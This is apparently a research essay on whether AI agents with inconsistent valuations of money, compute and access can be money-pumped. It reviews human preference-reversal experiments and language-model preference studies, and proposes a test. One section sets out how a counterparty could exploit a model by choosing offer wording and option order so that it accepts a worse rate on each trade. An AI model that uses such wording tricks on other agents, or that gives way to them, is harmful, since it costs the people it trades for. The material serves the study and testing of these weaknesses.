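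AI Impacts' conditions for an agent to change itself fit the same comparison. N, q and L together give the realistic chance of loss. C is higher when the agent has trouble detecting the inconsistency or changing its own preferences, and effectively infinite if either is impossible.

Even a large expected loss gives an agent no reason to become consistent unless it minds the loss, and the agent may have wanted what looks like a money pump. Grace compares this to a round trip to Paris. The traveler ends up back home with less money, and the airline could claim to have money-pumped them, but they wanted the trip. Likewise, an agent that buys a pass for $17, uses it and resells it for $16 has paid a dollar for access.

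An agent with inconsistent preferences may have no reason, by those preferences, to make them consistent. Suppose an agent will buy or sell an hour of compute at either $1 or $2. By combining these trades, it can move between any two mixtures of hours and dollars, including from more of both to less of both. Taken literally, its preferences make it indifferent among all these mixtures, so they give it no reason to avoid the loss. People with slightly inconsistent preferences do object to losing money. But the argument that agents should become consistent to avoid losses is incomplete without an explanation of why an AI agent would object too.

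### Waste without an adversary

A better argument for consistency is that inconsistent rates waste resources even when nobody exploits the agent. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million can spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three lives or $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one. If he paid for the transplant instead of ten such machines, which would cost the same, 29 more people would die, although nobody had cheated him.

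An agent that divides money and compute between two tasks can make the same mistake. Suppose it has $100 for data and 40 hours of compute, and splits both equally between a market study and a price forecast. With this split, another hour would help the study as much as another $4 of data, but would help the forecast only as much as another $1. The agent could move ten hours to the study and $20 to the forecast.

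| | Market study | Price forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour is as useful as | $4 of data | $1 of data | |
| Before | 20 hours, $50 | 20 hours, $50 | 40 hours, $100 |
| After | 30 hours, $30 | 10 hours, $70 | 40 hours, $100 |
| Benefit, in dollars of data | $20 | $10 | $30 |

Both tasks go better, and the agent uses no extra resources. The table assumes that every hour is equally useful, but each extra hour would probably help the study a little less, so the benefit would be smaller. The agent could keep improving until an hour was worth the same amount of data in both tasks, and it would then be using one exchange rate.

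This kind of waste doesn't depend on meeting an exploiter. If the agent divides resources this way 30 times a month and wastes $30 each time, it loses $900 a month, compared with 30 cents from exploitation in the earlier example. Rates that change over time can also be wasteful. AI Impacts describes a company that cycles through three chief executives, trying to expand into textiles one week and to cut everything outside its central business the next.

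The argument works best for one agent with a shared budget and a measured outcome. Without a measure of how well each task went, nobody can tell that moving ten hours from one task to another would help. A loss to a counterparty appears in the accounts, but waste shows up only when someone compares the result with what another allocation would have achieved. Training can provide that comparison if it scores the results and penalizes compute use.

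Even then, the argument doesn't always lead to one exact rate. Suppose Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and there are none in between. His choices are equally consistent with a rate of $510,000 and one of $590,000. Large, indivisible options can also make it sensible to accept a higher cost per life. With $4 million left, Robert can't afford a $5 million program that would save 15 lives, so he may choose one that saves eight lives for $4 million. An agent that has to reserve processors in blocks of eight hours faces the same problem.

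The argument fails when the agent can't move resources between tasks. If the study and the forecast belong to different clients with separate budgets, the agent can't take hours from one client to help the other. It may then be right to value an hour at $4 in one task and $1 in the other.

One-way conversion makes the value of an hour of compute more similar across separate budgets, though not necessarily equal. Suppose each client's budget can buy compute at $2 an hour but can't sell it. The agent should keep buying hours for the study until another hour is worth only $2 of data. It can't sell the spare hours in the forecast, so an hour there may still be worth $1. The vendor's price is therefore the most an extra hour should be worth in any task, but an hour can be worth less.

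The argument from waste applies least well to access. Robert can spend any dollar on any option, but a login to one client's database is no use on another client's project, and giving it up usually frees nothing the agent could use elsewhere. Avoiding waste is therefore a good reason for an agent to compare money with compute on one scale within a budget, but a much weaker reason to include access or to use the same scale across budgets.

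*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar design. It argues that rational agents need not maximize expected utility, and that developers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit any single utility function.

### Whether irrational preferences predict behavior

Philosophers who defend money-pump arguments can accept almost everything above, because they think one possible pump is enough to show that preferences are irrational, even if the agent never encounters it. They argue that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on which situations it happens to face. This defense doesn't claim that consistent preferences are useful or that circular ones are likely to do harm.

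The defense can predict how AI agents will behave only if we also assume that capable agents will have rational preferences. That might be true of an agent that examines its own preferences, accepts the argument and can change itself, but it is less likely to be true of an agent that changes only through training. Suppose two agents get the same scores in training, and one of them has inconsistent rates that no counterparty exploits and no shared budget exposes. The scores would not lead training to favor the consistent agent.

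Training could also produce an agent that defenders of money-pump arguments would consider irrational. If buying back what it had just sold lowered an agent's score, training could easily instill an aversion to doing so without changing the agent's exchange rates. Defenders regard this aversion as irrational if the agent holds it for its own sake, because by the time of the last trade the earlier ones can't be undone.

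## Experiments with people: does trading make valuations consistent?

For about forty years, researchers have tested whether people who lose money through inconsistent valuations become more consistent, a longer record than exists for any other kind of agent. The experiments bear mainly on two of the assumptions behind the money-pump argument. The first is that a loss changes the agent. The second is that the change leaves it with consistent exchange rates rather than just a habit of avoiding one bad trade.

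### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Suppose someone can choose between an 81% chance of winning £4 and a 19% chance of winning £18. Many people choose the first gamble (the safer bet) but put a higher price on the second (the long shot). Psychologists call this a preference reversal. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) first reported it. When subjects played for real payoffs, 32% of choices showed this pattern and 5% showed the opposite one. The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), but confirmed it. With real money at stake, 26% of choices showed the pattern and 8% showed the opposite one.

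A preference reversal is enough to make a money pump possible. Suppose a person prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5, but would rather have the safer bet. A counterparty can sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $3. The person ends up $2 poorer, with neither bet. This is the same circle as the one through money, compute and access, with the two bets replacing the last two.

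Most preference reversals occur because people value a gamble differently when they price it than when they choose. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, picked a sum of money for each pair of gambles and asked subjects to choose between that sum and each gamble. In about two thirds of the reversals where the sum lay between the subject's two prices, the subject overpriced the long shot, choosing the money over it despite having priced it higher. Only 10% involved circular choices. An agent that learned one exchange rate while shopping and another while scheduling jobs would have a similar problem.

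Some of the inconsistency may be random error. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalyzed existing data in *Preference Reversals* and found that when payments rewarded truthful answers, stable preferences plus random error explained behavior as well as any model could. Such errors can still cost a person money if they have to trade at the prices they stated.

### Running the pump on students

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, did hold people to their stated choices and prices. According to a review by Braga (2003), *Preference Reversal*, subjects chose between the gambles in six pairs, priced all twelve gambles, and later repeated both tasks. In one treatment, the experimenters ended each run by taking subjects once around the circle of trades for every pair on which they had reversed. Subjects knew that the experimenters could make any trade that fitted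 their answers, but nobody told them about the money pump.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per subject, with the pump | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Reversals per subject, without it | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Average gap between the two prices, with the pump | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Average gap between the two prices, without it | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Reversals fell by a third among subjects who had lost money and by about a tenth among the others. But the first group had started with more reversals, and both groups ended up reversing on more than a quarter of the pairs. The size of the reversals is more informative. Multiplying the number of reversals by the average gap gives roughly what a counterparty could take from one subject in one pass. That amount fell from $7.91 to $2.83 (64%) in the first group and from $9.05 to $5.73 (37%) in the second. So after one set of losses, a counterparty could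 take less money from people, but most of them were still inconsistent. Practice alone probably accounts for part of the change.

Without a money pump, subjects in these experiments had little to gain from consistency. Braga reports that the economist Glenn Harrison calculated the average cost of inconsistent answers in one earlier experiment as 0.64 cents per decision, or about 12 cents if that decision was the one played for money. Braga objects that the true cost depends on what a gamble is worth to the subject, which nobody can observe, and could easily be four times as high. Even then, the cost would be well below the price gaps in the table.

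Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, showed 83 subjects three pairs of gambles, one pair at a time, and repeated the money pump on each pair until the subject's prices agreed with their choice. The 29 subjects who reversed on the first pair stopped reversing after an average of 1.7 rounds of losses. The table shows results for all subjects as they moved through the later pairs, using the figures in Braga's review.

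| | Reversed, among people already pumped | Reversed, among people not yet pumped |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | | 29 of 83 |
| Second pair | 5 of 29 | 11 of 54 |
| Third pair | 1 of 40 | 6 of 43 |

On the second pair, the 29 people who had just lost money were about as likely to reverse as those who hadn't. This was still a large improvement, since all 29 had reversed on the first pair. By the third pair, almost none of the people who had ever lost money reversed, while 14% of the others still did.

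It is less clear what these subjects learned. They had no chance of playing the gambles, so, as Braga points out, it didn't matter which ones they liked. Because the experimenters compelled them to trade, they could stop their losses only by stating prices in the same order as their choices. An agent outside a laboratory can refuse a swap, demand a premium or stop dealing with whoever keeps winning.

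People seem to rely on defenses like these in ordinary life. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, argue that transparent money pumps occur outside the laboratory mostly as confidence tricks. They think a simple rule, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail, probably protects people more than consistent preferences do. The pumping experiments therefore support the claim that losses make preferences consistent only for cases where people have no easier way to stop the loss.

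### Transfer to other decisions

*Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) tested whether people stay consistent when no one is exploiting their inconsistencies. People made some decisions under market-like discipline and others without it. The consistency carried over to the decisions made without it, even to hypothetical choices and to gambles whose prizes were environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear. In a later experiment that Loomes and colleagues describe, Cherry and Shogren also made people more consistent by teaching them about money pumps through hypothetical examples, without taking any money from them.

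Subjects became consistent mostly by lowering their price for the long shot, rather than by raising their price for the safer bet or changing which gamble they chose. Cherry and Shogren also found that people who had been through the real or hypothetical pump gave lower prices for other low-probability gambles, including ones that were not part of a choice between two bets. These results suggest that people learned they were overpricing long shots, which is the error behind most reversals, rather than that they came to respect coherence in general. Learning to price long shots lower would make someone more consistent wherever long shots are involved, but it would not help a person whose rates disagree for some other reason.

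This is still more transfer than a skeptic might have predicted, since people didn't need a separate loss for each new gamble and some didn't need a loss at all.

### Experience in ordinary markets

In most trade no one is running a money pump, so the experience of ordinary traders is a better guide to what markets do. The best-known evidence concerns the endowment effect, the tendency of people to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2003) studied people in two working marketplaces, one of them for sportscards, and found that the effect shrank as their trading experience grew. A further test suggested that experience itself reduced the effect, and that the pattern was not only due to less attached people trading more.

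The learning appears to be slow. Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the “Endowment Effect”*, note that the endowment effect vanished only among sportscard traders who made at least six trades a month, typically over several years. When List brought people back for four weekly trading sessions, the effect declined but didn't disappear. In a 2004 follow-up with mugs and chocolate bars, the effect was weaker among traders who made eleven or more trades a month. They can hardly have learned the value of chocolate by trading sportscards, so Engelmann and Hollard suspected that experienced traders had become comfortable with trading itself.

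An experiment with 74 students in Martinique tested this idea. Over three rounds, each student received one of two goods, such as a packet of coffee or a packet of rice, and could trade it with others. In some sessions, trading was voluntary. In the others, students who still had their original type of good at the end of a round had to give it back. Afterwards, each student received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of copy paper, and the experimenter privately offered to swap it for the other. Because the gift didn't depend on the students' tastes, about half should have wanted to swap.

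An average of 32% of participants swapped after voluntary trading, and 46% after forced trading. The endowment effect was statistically significant in the first group and undetectable in the second, although the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.054). Engelmann and Hollard conclude that a free market is "a poor teacher", because people who are nervous about trading avoid the trades that would reassure them. Among students in the voluntary sessions, those who had traded two or three times were no more likely to swap at the end than those who had never traded, but each of these groups had only ten people.

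If this explanation is right, forced trading reduced a conversion friction, distrust of the trade itself, without changing how much anyone valued coffee or copy paper. The endowment effect may also depend on how experimenters hand out the goods. Engelmann and Hollard cite work by Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler, who made the effect disappear by changing the procedure and suggest that subjects may keep a good partly because returning it feels like rejecting a gift.

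It would also be odd if a fear of money pumps removed the endowment effect, since the effect protects traders against pumps in the same way as a premium on every swap, and makes them miss the same trades. If List's traders learned from their results, it was probably from missed gains. His findings therefore support the argument from waste better than the argument from exploitation.

Experience doesn't remove every inconsistency either. Loomes and colleagues cite another study by List in which professional sportscard dealers showed a "more is less" effect, valuing a set of cards less than just some of the cards in it.

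Trading experience isn't always necessary for consistent valuations, either. Braga describes a 1994 experiment by Peter Bohm in which finance students and bank employees compared 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months with 1,200 kronor in fifteen months. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one. Among 32 students bidding in a real auction, only 15% did so, and reversals in the other direction were about as common. The auction took place only once, so these students had no earlier rounds to learn from. Real money and a familiar subject may have been enough to make most of their valuations consistent.

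### Drifting toward the market price

Some apparent gains in consistency may be imitation. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden contrast two accounts of how people's bids change when they bid repeatedly in the same market. The first is market discipline, in which people who pay too much or miss a bargain correct that mistake next time. The second is shaping, in which people who are unsure what something is worth move their bids toward the last market price, even when that price is no evidence of its value to them.

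The two are easy to confuse in a common type of experiment. Suppose five people ask £3, £4, £5, £6 and £7 for a gamble, and the person asking least sells it at the second-lowest asking price, £4. If everyone then moves their asking price halfway toward £4, the new prices are £3.50, £4, £4.50, £5 and £5.50. The median has fallen from £5 to £4.50, so the group seems less attached to the gamble, although nobody has learned anything about it. In an auction to buy, the same process raises the median bid, so the gap between selling and buying prices shrinks whether or not anyone's judgment improves.

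Loomes and colleagues cite ten-person auctions for coffee mugs in which Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler found a pattern of this kind. When the second-best offer set the price, buying bids rose with repetition and selling prices fell. When the ninth-best offer set it, the opposite happened, so the gap between buying bids and selling prices grew. If repetition only revealed what people thought a mug was worth, changing the pricing rule shouldn't have reversed the result.

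Shaping may also explain a prominent result in favor of markets. In a 1996 experiment by James Cox and David Grether, subjects sold gambles in second-price auctions that repeated five times. When subjects chose the safer bet over the long shot, they still priced the long shot higher 75% of the time in the first auction, but only 28% of the time in the fifth. But asking prices followed earlier market prices, and the low prices this kind of auction produces would pull down the widely scattered valuations of the long shot the most. Another explanation, from Braga, is that sellers learned how often long shots lose, because four of the five played out their gamble each time.

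Loomes, Starmer and Sugden designed an experiment that shaping couldn't easily distort. They put 175 students into 33 trading groups of five or seven and had them buy and sell the two gambles described at the start, with six rounds of each auction. The median bid set the price, so shaping would push bids up and down equally. They also analysed the price-setting bids separately, because shaping moves other people's bids toward the price but leaves the price-setter's bid unchanged. At the end, each student chose between the two gambles.

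| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price minus buying price for the long shot, all students | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| The same gap, price-setting traders only | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| Students who reversed, by selling prices | 59 of 175 | 61 of 175 |
| Students who reversed, by buying prices | 49 of 175 | 53 of 175 |

The gap between buying and selling prices closed almost completely for the traders who set the price, which supports market discipline. But preference reversals didn't become rarer. Measured with selling prices, reversals of the usual kind fell from 49 to 42, while the opposite kind rose from 10 to 19. The students chose between the gambles only once, so repeated choices might have come into line with the prices. Loomes and colleagues think this unlikely, because people tend to choose more cautiously with repetition, and a shift toward the safer bet would have produced more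 reversals.

The difference between the two results is probably due to feedback. After each auction, students learned the price of one gamble and whether they had traded. They could learn from this that they were asking too much, but not that their prices for two gambles contradicted their choice between them, which is what a reversal is. The researchers suggest that people construct a price when asked for one, perhaps by starting from the size of the prize and adjusting down too little. Nothing in the auction would correct this. After six rounds, the average price-setting trader still valued the long shot above its expected value of £3.42.

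Shaping could still lead to a common valuation if the market prices that people copy are consistent with one another. Here, those prices came from people making the same mistake.

### Resources that people keep apart

Outside the laboratory, people can treat two forms of wealth differently for years. In *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro (2018) studied SNAP, the main US food-assistance program, using nearly seven years of purchases by almost half a million regular customers of a grocery chain. Recipients can spend SNAP benefits on most groceries but not on other goods. For most recipients, this restriction shouldn't matter. If a household spends $500 a month on food and receives $200 in benefits, another $100 of benefits frees $100 of its own cash, which it can spend on anything.

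Households spent 50 to 60 cents of each extra dollar of benefits on eligible food, but no more than about 10 cents of each extra dollar of cash. The difference remained among households whose food spending exceeded their benefits. Hastings and Shapiro conclude that a model of mental accounting, in which people assign money to separate budgets, can explain the pattern.

No one can profit from this inconsistency by trading with the household in a circle, because the store sells at posted prices and the program forbids selling benefits for cash. The household may buy somewhat more food than it would if it pooled the money, but the cost is hard to see and it may not regret it. An agent with a compute quota and a cash budget could behave similarly, using the quota freely and the cash sparingly, even when either could cover the same job.

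In *The Impact of Money on an African Subsistence Economy* (1959), the anthropologist Paul Bohannan reported that the Tiv of central Nigeria had divided goods into three spheres of exchange. The lowest contained food, tools and small livestock. The second, which carried more prestige, contained cattle, brass rods, a type of white cloth and formerly slaves. The highest consisted of rights over people, chiefly women given in marriage. People traded freely within a sphere. Exchanging food for brass rods brought admiration, but giving up brass rods for food was a humiliation that people accepted only in great need. Each such exchange moved one person up and the other down, so anyone who wanted to trade up had to wait for someone desperate enough to trade down.

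General-purpose money weakened these boundaries. The British colonial government demanded taxes in coin, Tiv farmers grew crops to sell for it, and people could then put a price in coin on goods from any sphere. In Bohannan's account, a common scale emerged because people needed coin for taxes and could also use it to convert between goods, without anyone having to exploit the Tiv's old valuations. The historian David Dorward later disputed how separate the spheres had been, arguing in *Precolonial Tiv Trade and Cloth Currency* (1976) that cloth already served as a fairly general currency before colonial rule.

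### From people to trained agents

The slowness of human learning is the result least likely to carry over to AI agents. A sportscard trader may take years to make a few hundred trades, while a training run can correct a model thousands of times much faster. Engelmann and Hollard's nervous traders avoided the trades they could have learned from, but a developer can make an agent try them, much as the experimenters did with people.

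However, more corrections don't help if they carry the wrong information. Six rounds of auction prices left preference reversals unchanged because the feedback concerned one gamble at a time, and thousands more rounds might not have helped. Chu and Chu's subjects needed fewer than two losses on average to stop reversing, because each loss immediately followed an inconsistent set of answers. This difference depends more on the feedback than on the learner, so it probably applies to trained agents too. An agent that gets a score for each purchase could learn good prices for compute and still have inconsistent exchange rates among money, compute and access.

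The transfer that Cherry and colleagues found is harder to extend to AI agents. Their subjects could understand how inconsistent choices had lost them money and apply that idea to choices about grizzly bears. A model might do the same, or training might change only its answers to gambles that resemble the ones it lost on.

People also learn as they trade, because they can remember their losses. A deployed agent that its developer no longer updates can't do this unless it keeps notes or the developer trains the next version on its losses. Frequent trade after deployment may therefore do less to make an agent's valuations consistent than the same amount of trade would do for a person's, even if the agent loses more.

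## Laboratory tests of how consistently language models value things

How much a counterparty could take from an AI agent depends on how inconsistent the agent's valuations are to begin with. Researchers can measure this more thoroughly in language models than in people, because a model will answer the same question thousands of times without remembering its earlier answers. In most studies, researchers repeatedly ask a model to choose between two options and check whether its choices fit a single scale of value.

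### Fitting one scale to many choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two events they preferred. The pairs were drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented every pair in both orders and fitted a score to each event. Their statistical model lets an event's value vary randomly around an average, so it predicts that a language model will usually, but not always, choose the event with the higher average value.

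Such scores fitted the choices of larger models better, and those models also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, less than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if a coin toss had settled each pair. But 500 events make about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 0.1% would still leave some 20,000 cycles for a counterparty to choose from.

To find exchange rates between goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each good X, showing how its score U rose with the quantity N:

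U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The constants a and b differ for each good. Two amounts are worth the same if their scores are equal. The curves for GPT-4o implied that the model valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States.

Curves of this kind place every good on one scale, so the exchange rates they imply are always consistent, even when the model's answers contradict each other. The contradictions would show up only as a poorer fit, so the curves can't reveal the inconsistency that a money pump requires.

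Critics also doubted that the exchange rates describe trades. The models had to say which state of the world they preferred, so they could have read the question as a choice between two pieces of news, where choosing one didn't mean giving up the other. When one critic reran the test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with wording that spelled out who would die under each option, the preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. The study's lead author replied that the new wording described a different situation, and that the values were otherwise stable across phrasings and during long coding tasks. But the lead author agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that the exchange rates were much closer to 1 when a model could reason before answering.

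The fitted scores also predicted models' answers to open questions less well. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option a little over 60% of the time.

### Options described by numbers

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models the narrower task of choosing between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). Each model had to answer with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster applied six tests of rationality to the choices.

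| Property | What the test checks | Range of scores (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the listed letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | The model is equally likely to pick either of two identical investments | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | The model favors an investment with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | A model that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
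| Continuity | As one investment gradually improves, the model switches to it at some point | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third investment that is worse than both leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, and the exception was Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857. Their choices also came close to following one exchange rate between return and risk. Buchanan and Foster fitted the formula

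V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where V is the value of an investment, μ its expected return, σ its standard deviation, and β the model's dislike of risk. Every model was risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose the choice is between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 15% and a 12% return with one of 30%. A model with a β of 0.003 takes the riskier investment, and a model with a β of 0.011 takes the safer one.

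The models did much worse at ignoring things that shouldn't matter. In the seven open-weight models (those whose internal numbers anyone can inspect), the order of the options never decided the choice when one investment was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% when the two investments were about equally attractive. For Gemma 2, being listed first was worth roughly three percentage points of return. Adding a useless third option also affected the choice between the original two. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 on that test corresponds to a change in the odds between them by a factor of about 15.

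The high transitivity scores depend partly on a correction for order. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results before looking for cycles. The scores therefore measure how consistent a model looks to someone who asks about each pair in both orders and averages the answers, which a counterparty has no reason to do.

When four of the models explained their thinking before choosing, the order of the options influenced all four more strongly, and one switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. These were small models, with at most nine billion parameters, and stronger reasoning models may do better.

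### Installing an exchange rate by training

A developer can directly train a model to use a chosen exchange rate. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B, whose β was originally about 0.009. For each training pair, they used the formula to calculate how much better one investment should be than the other at a target β. They converted that difference into target odds of choosing that investment, then adjusted the model's weights until its actual odds came close. On pairs the model hadn't seen in training, a target of 0.0001 produced a β of 0.000087, and 0.0045 produced 0.00456.

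The model could have the right exchange rate and still be inconsistent in other ways. An earlier version with the target of 0.0045 scored only 0.587 for ignoring a useless third option. Buchanan and Foster then added training penalties for forming cycles and for being swayed by order or useless options. That score rose to 0.800, but transitivity fell from 0.999 to 0.958, with 5 of 120 triples forming cycles. The untrained model had scored 0.920 for ignoring useless options, probably because its preferences were too weak to shift much.

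Training like this can give agents a common valuation without any trade or loss. A company that wanted its agents to treat an hour of compute as worth $2 could train them to do so, and would have an ordinary business reason to. But the experiment covers only one exchange rate in one kind of question, and doesn't show that an agent would apply the rate to purchases during a long task.

### Several rankings in one model

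Models look less consistent when they have no numbers to compare. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models pairs of items and asked which joke was funnier, which pedestrian a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders, with four wordings and random letters as labels.

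Random error can make a model's choices inconsistent even if it has one ranking, so the researchers used a test that such a model should still pass. The test, strong stochastic transitivity, is a rule about how often a chooser should pick each option. Suppose a model picks a database login over ten hours of compute 70% of the time, and ten hours of compute over $15 80% of the time. If it has one ranking plus random error, the login and the $15 differ in value more than either pair does, so error should reverse that choice less often. The model should then pick the login over the $15 at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, it breaks the rule, although its usual choices still form a ranking. If it does so only 40% of the time, its usual choices form a cycle, because it usually picks the $15 over the login.

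Chawla and colleagues compared the violations they observed with those in 1,000 simulated datasets, each generated from a single noisy ranking. Nearly every combination of model and task had more violations than noise could explain, even when the researchers held wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

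Their explanation is that one model contains several rankings, each consistent in itself, and draws on a different one from answer to answer. The company board described earlier produced circular preferences by majority vote in the same way. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, uses this mechanism to argue that language models will always be open to money pumps. His example works as follows for three resources:

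| Probability | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | login | compute | cash |
| 20% | compute | cash | login |
| 20% | cash | login | compute |
| 20% | cash | compute | login |

The model prefers the login to compute, compute to cash, and cash to the login, each with a probability of 60%. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will pay a little for each swap and end up with the item it started with. If it samples its answers at random, as chatbots usually do, such a cycle is possible whenever its answers can reflect two different rankings.

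Goldstein thinks more computing power can't fix this, because training to predict text rewards a model for spreading its probability over several plausible answers. That conclusion is too strong for models that always give their most likely answer. If one ranking has more than half the probability, all their answers will follow it and no cycle will appear. Training can make one ranking that likely, at least in a narrow domain. GPT-4o and three other models, for example, had perfect transitivity scores on the investments. Goldstein also accepts that a model can stay consistent within one conversation, where it can see its previous answers. His money pump therefore works best on an agent that starts each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones, or on many copies of one model that don't share information.

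Chawla and colleagues tested whether several rankings describe choices better than one by predicting choices between pairs they had left out of the fit. Using up to five rankings predicted these choices at least as well as using one in most cases, with the largest gains on pedestrians and half-lives. The rankings sometimes had a clear meaning. For example, the same method applied to human answers about pedestrians gave 59% of the weight to a ranking under which children and pregnant women were protected, and 26% to one under which doctors and executives were.

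This explanation is incomplete, however. For Gemma 4 31B, the fit produced only one ranking on three of the four tasks, yet the model's choices on those tasks broke the rule more often than noise would explain. The researchers acknowledge that errors linked across items could be mistaken for several rankings.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they appear to, partly because they set different standards. Mazeika and colleagues and Buchanan and Foster counted cycles, but a model can fail strong stochastic transitivity even if its usual choices never form a cycle. The 500 events were also very varied, so most pairs probably had an obvious preferred option, whereas it can be hard to choose between two pedestrians or two jokes.

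Consistency also seems to depend on the kind of question. Models are most consistent when the prompt states the relevant amounts, as it does for investments, and less consistent when they have to weigh one person's life against another's. They were also inconsistent on numerical questions about populations and half-lives, apparently because they had to recall the figures. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

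Both 2026 studies tested Gemma 4 31B, so their results can be roughly compared. In one, it scored 0.968 for transitivity on investments. In the other, its excess violations were about as large for half-lives as for pedestrians, and about a third as large for city populations and jokes. Uncertainty about how two things compare, whether factual or moral, may therefore predict inconsistency better than the subject matter does.

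If so, an agent's exchange rate between money and compute should be fairly steady, because both come in stated amounts. Its rates for access should be less steady, because a login has no natural unit and its worth depends on what it gives access to and whether the task needs it. Any cycle of trades through all three resources includes two that involve access.

### When the counterparty writes the offer

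Researchers can treat the effects of wording and order as measurement error and average them away, but a counterparty can exploit them by choosing the wording that suits each trade. Sellers normally write their own product descriptions and offers, so this takes no special access to the agent.

The investment experiments show that wording can change a rate substantially. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of about 0.009 when the options were described in full sentences, but 0.00015, close to indifference to risk, when the same numbers appeared in a compact list. For Ministral 3 8B, β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. By the fitted formula, Ministral would swap a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30% for a 3% return with a standard deviation of 15% if offered the trade in full sentences. It would then swap that for a 7% return with a standard deviation of 30% if offered the trade as a list. After both trades,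 it would have the same risk as at the start and five percentage points less return. Ministral's choices are nearly random when the options are this close in value, so a counterparty might have to repeat each offer, which costs little if offers are free.

The same could happen with money, compute and access. An agent's exchange rates could be perfectly consistent on average, but a well-chosen wording could still make it accept 10% less in each trade.

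| | Average over wordings | Counterparty's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hours the agent accepts for $1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Passes it accepts for an hour | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Dollars it accepts for a pass | $20 | $18 |
| P, the product of the three | 1.00 | 0.729 |

If each transfer loses 5%, a counterparty who chose the wording would make about 18% on each full cycle of trades with this agent. A researcher who averaged over wordings would wrongly conclude that nobody could profit from such a cycle.

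An agent could remove much of a counterparty's influence, without changing its own values, by copying the amounts from every offer into its own format and comparing them in both orders before deciding. This wouldn't help if the agent's exchange rates were inconsistent even in that format.

### A test with money, compute and access

Rates between lives in different countries, or between return and risk, don't measure how an agent would trade money, compute and access. A test of those trades could use Buchanan and Foster's reversed menus and triples, but it would also have to vary the amounts, because a few fixed bundles could easily miss an inconsistency. The agent in the first example values an hour at $2 and a pass at either ten hours or $15. Its choices form a cycle among 9 hours, a pass and $16, but not among 20 hours, a pass and $5.

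The test could have five steps:

1. Give the agent a task, such as the market study, with $100, 40 hours of compute and a one-day pass. Its result should depend on how it uses them, so that the choices aren't just answers to a questionnaire.
2. For each pair of resources, offer swaps at many different amounts in separate conversations, and find the amount at which the agent accepts half the time. If it refuses at every amount, record that it has no rate for that pair.
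3. Repeat the offers in both directions, with the options in reversed order and in several wordings. A gap between the two directions would show that the agent demands a premium.
4. Multiply the three amounts around the circle to get P, first using the averages and then using the order and wording that are worst for the agent.
5. Offer the whole circle of trades, both within one conversation and across separate ones, and count what the agent has left.

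The circumstances have to stay the same throughout the test, so that a reasonable change of rate doesn't look like an inconsistency. The researchers should also run the test with and without a list of market prices, because an agent that copies consistent prices from a list will have a P close to 1 even if it would have been inconsistent without the list.

If each of the three amounts has an independent random error of about 5%, the error in P is about 9%. A measured P of 0.75 would then be clearly different from 1, but a P of 0.90 would not. Halving the error would take about four times as many offers.

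The last step matters because P only predicts a loss. If P is well below 1 but the agent stops before the final trade, it is avoiding the loss by some means other than valuing everything on one scale.

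## Experiments in which AI agents face counterparties seeking profit

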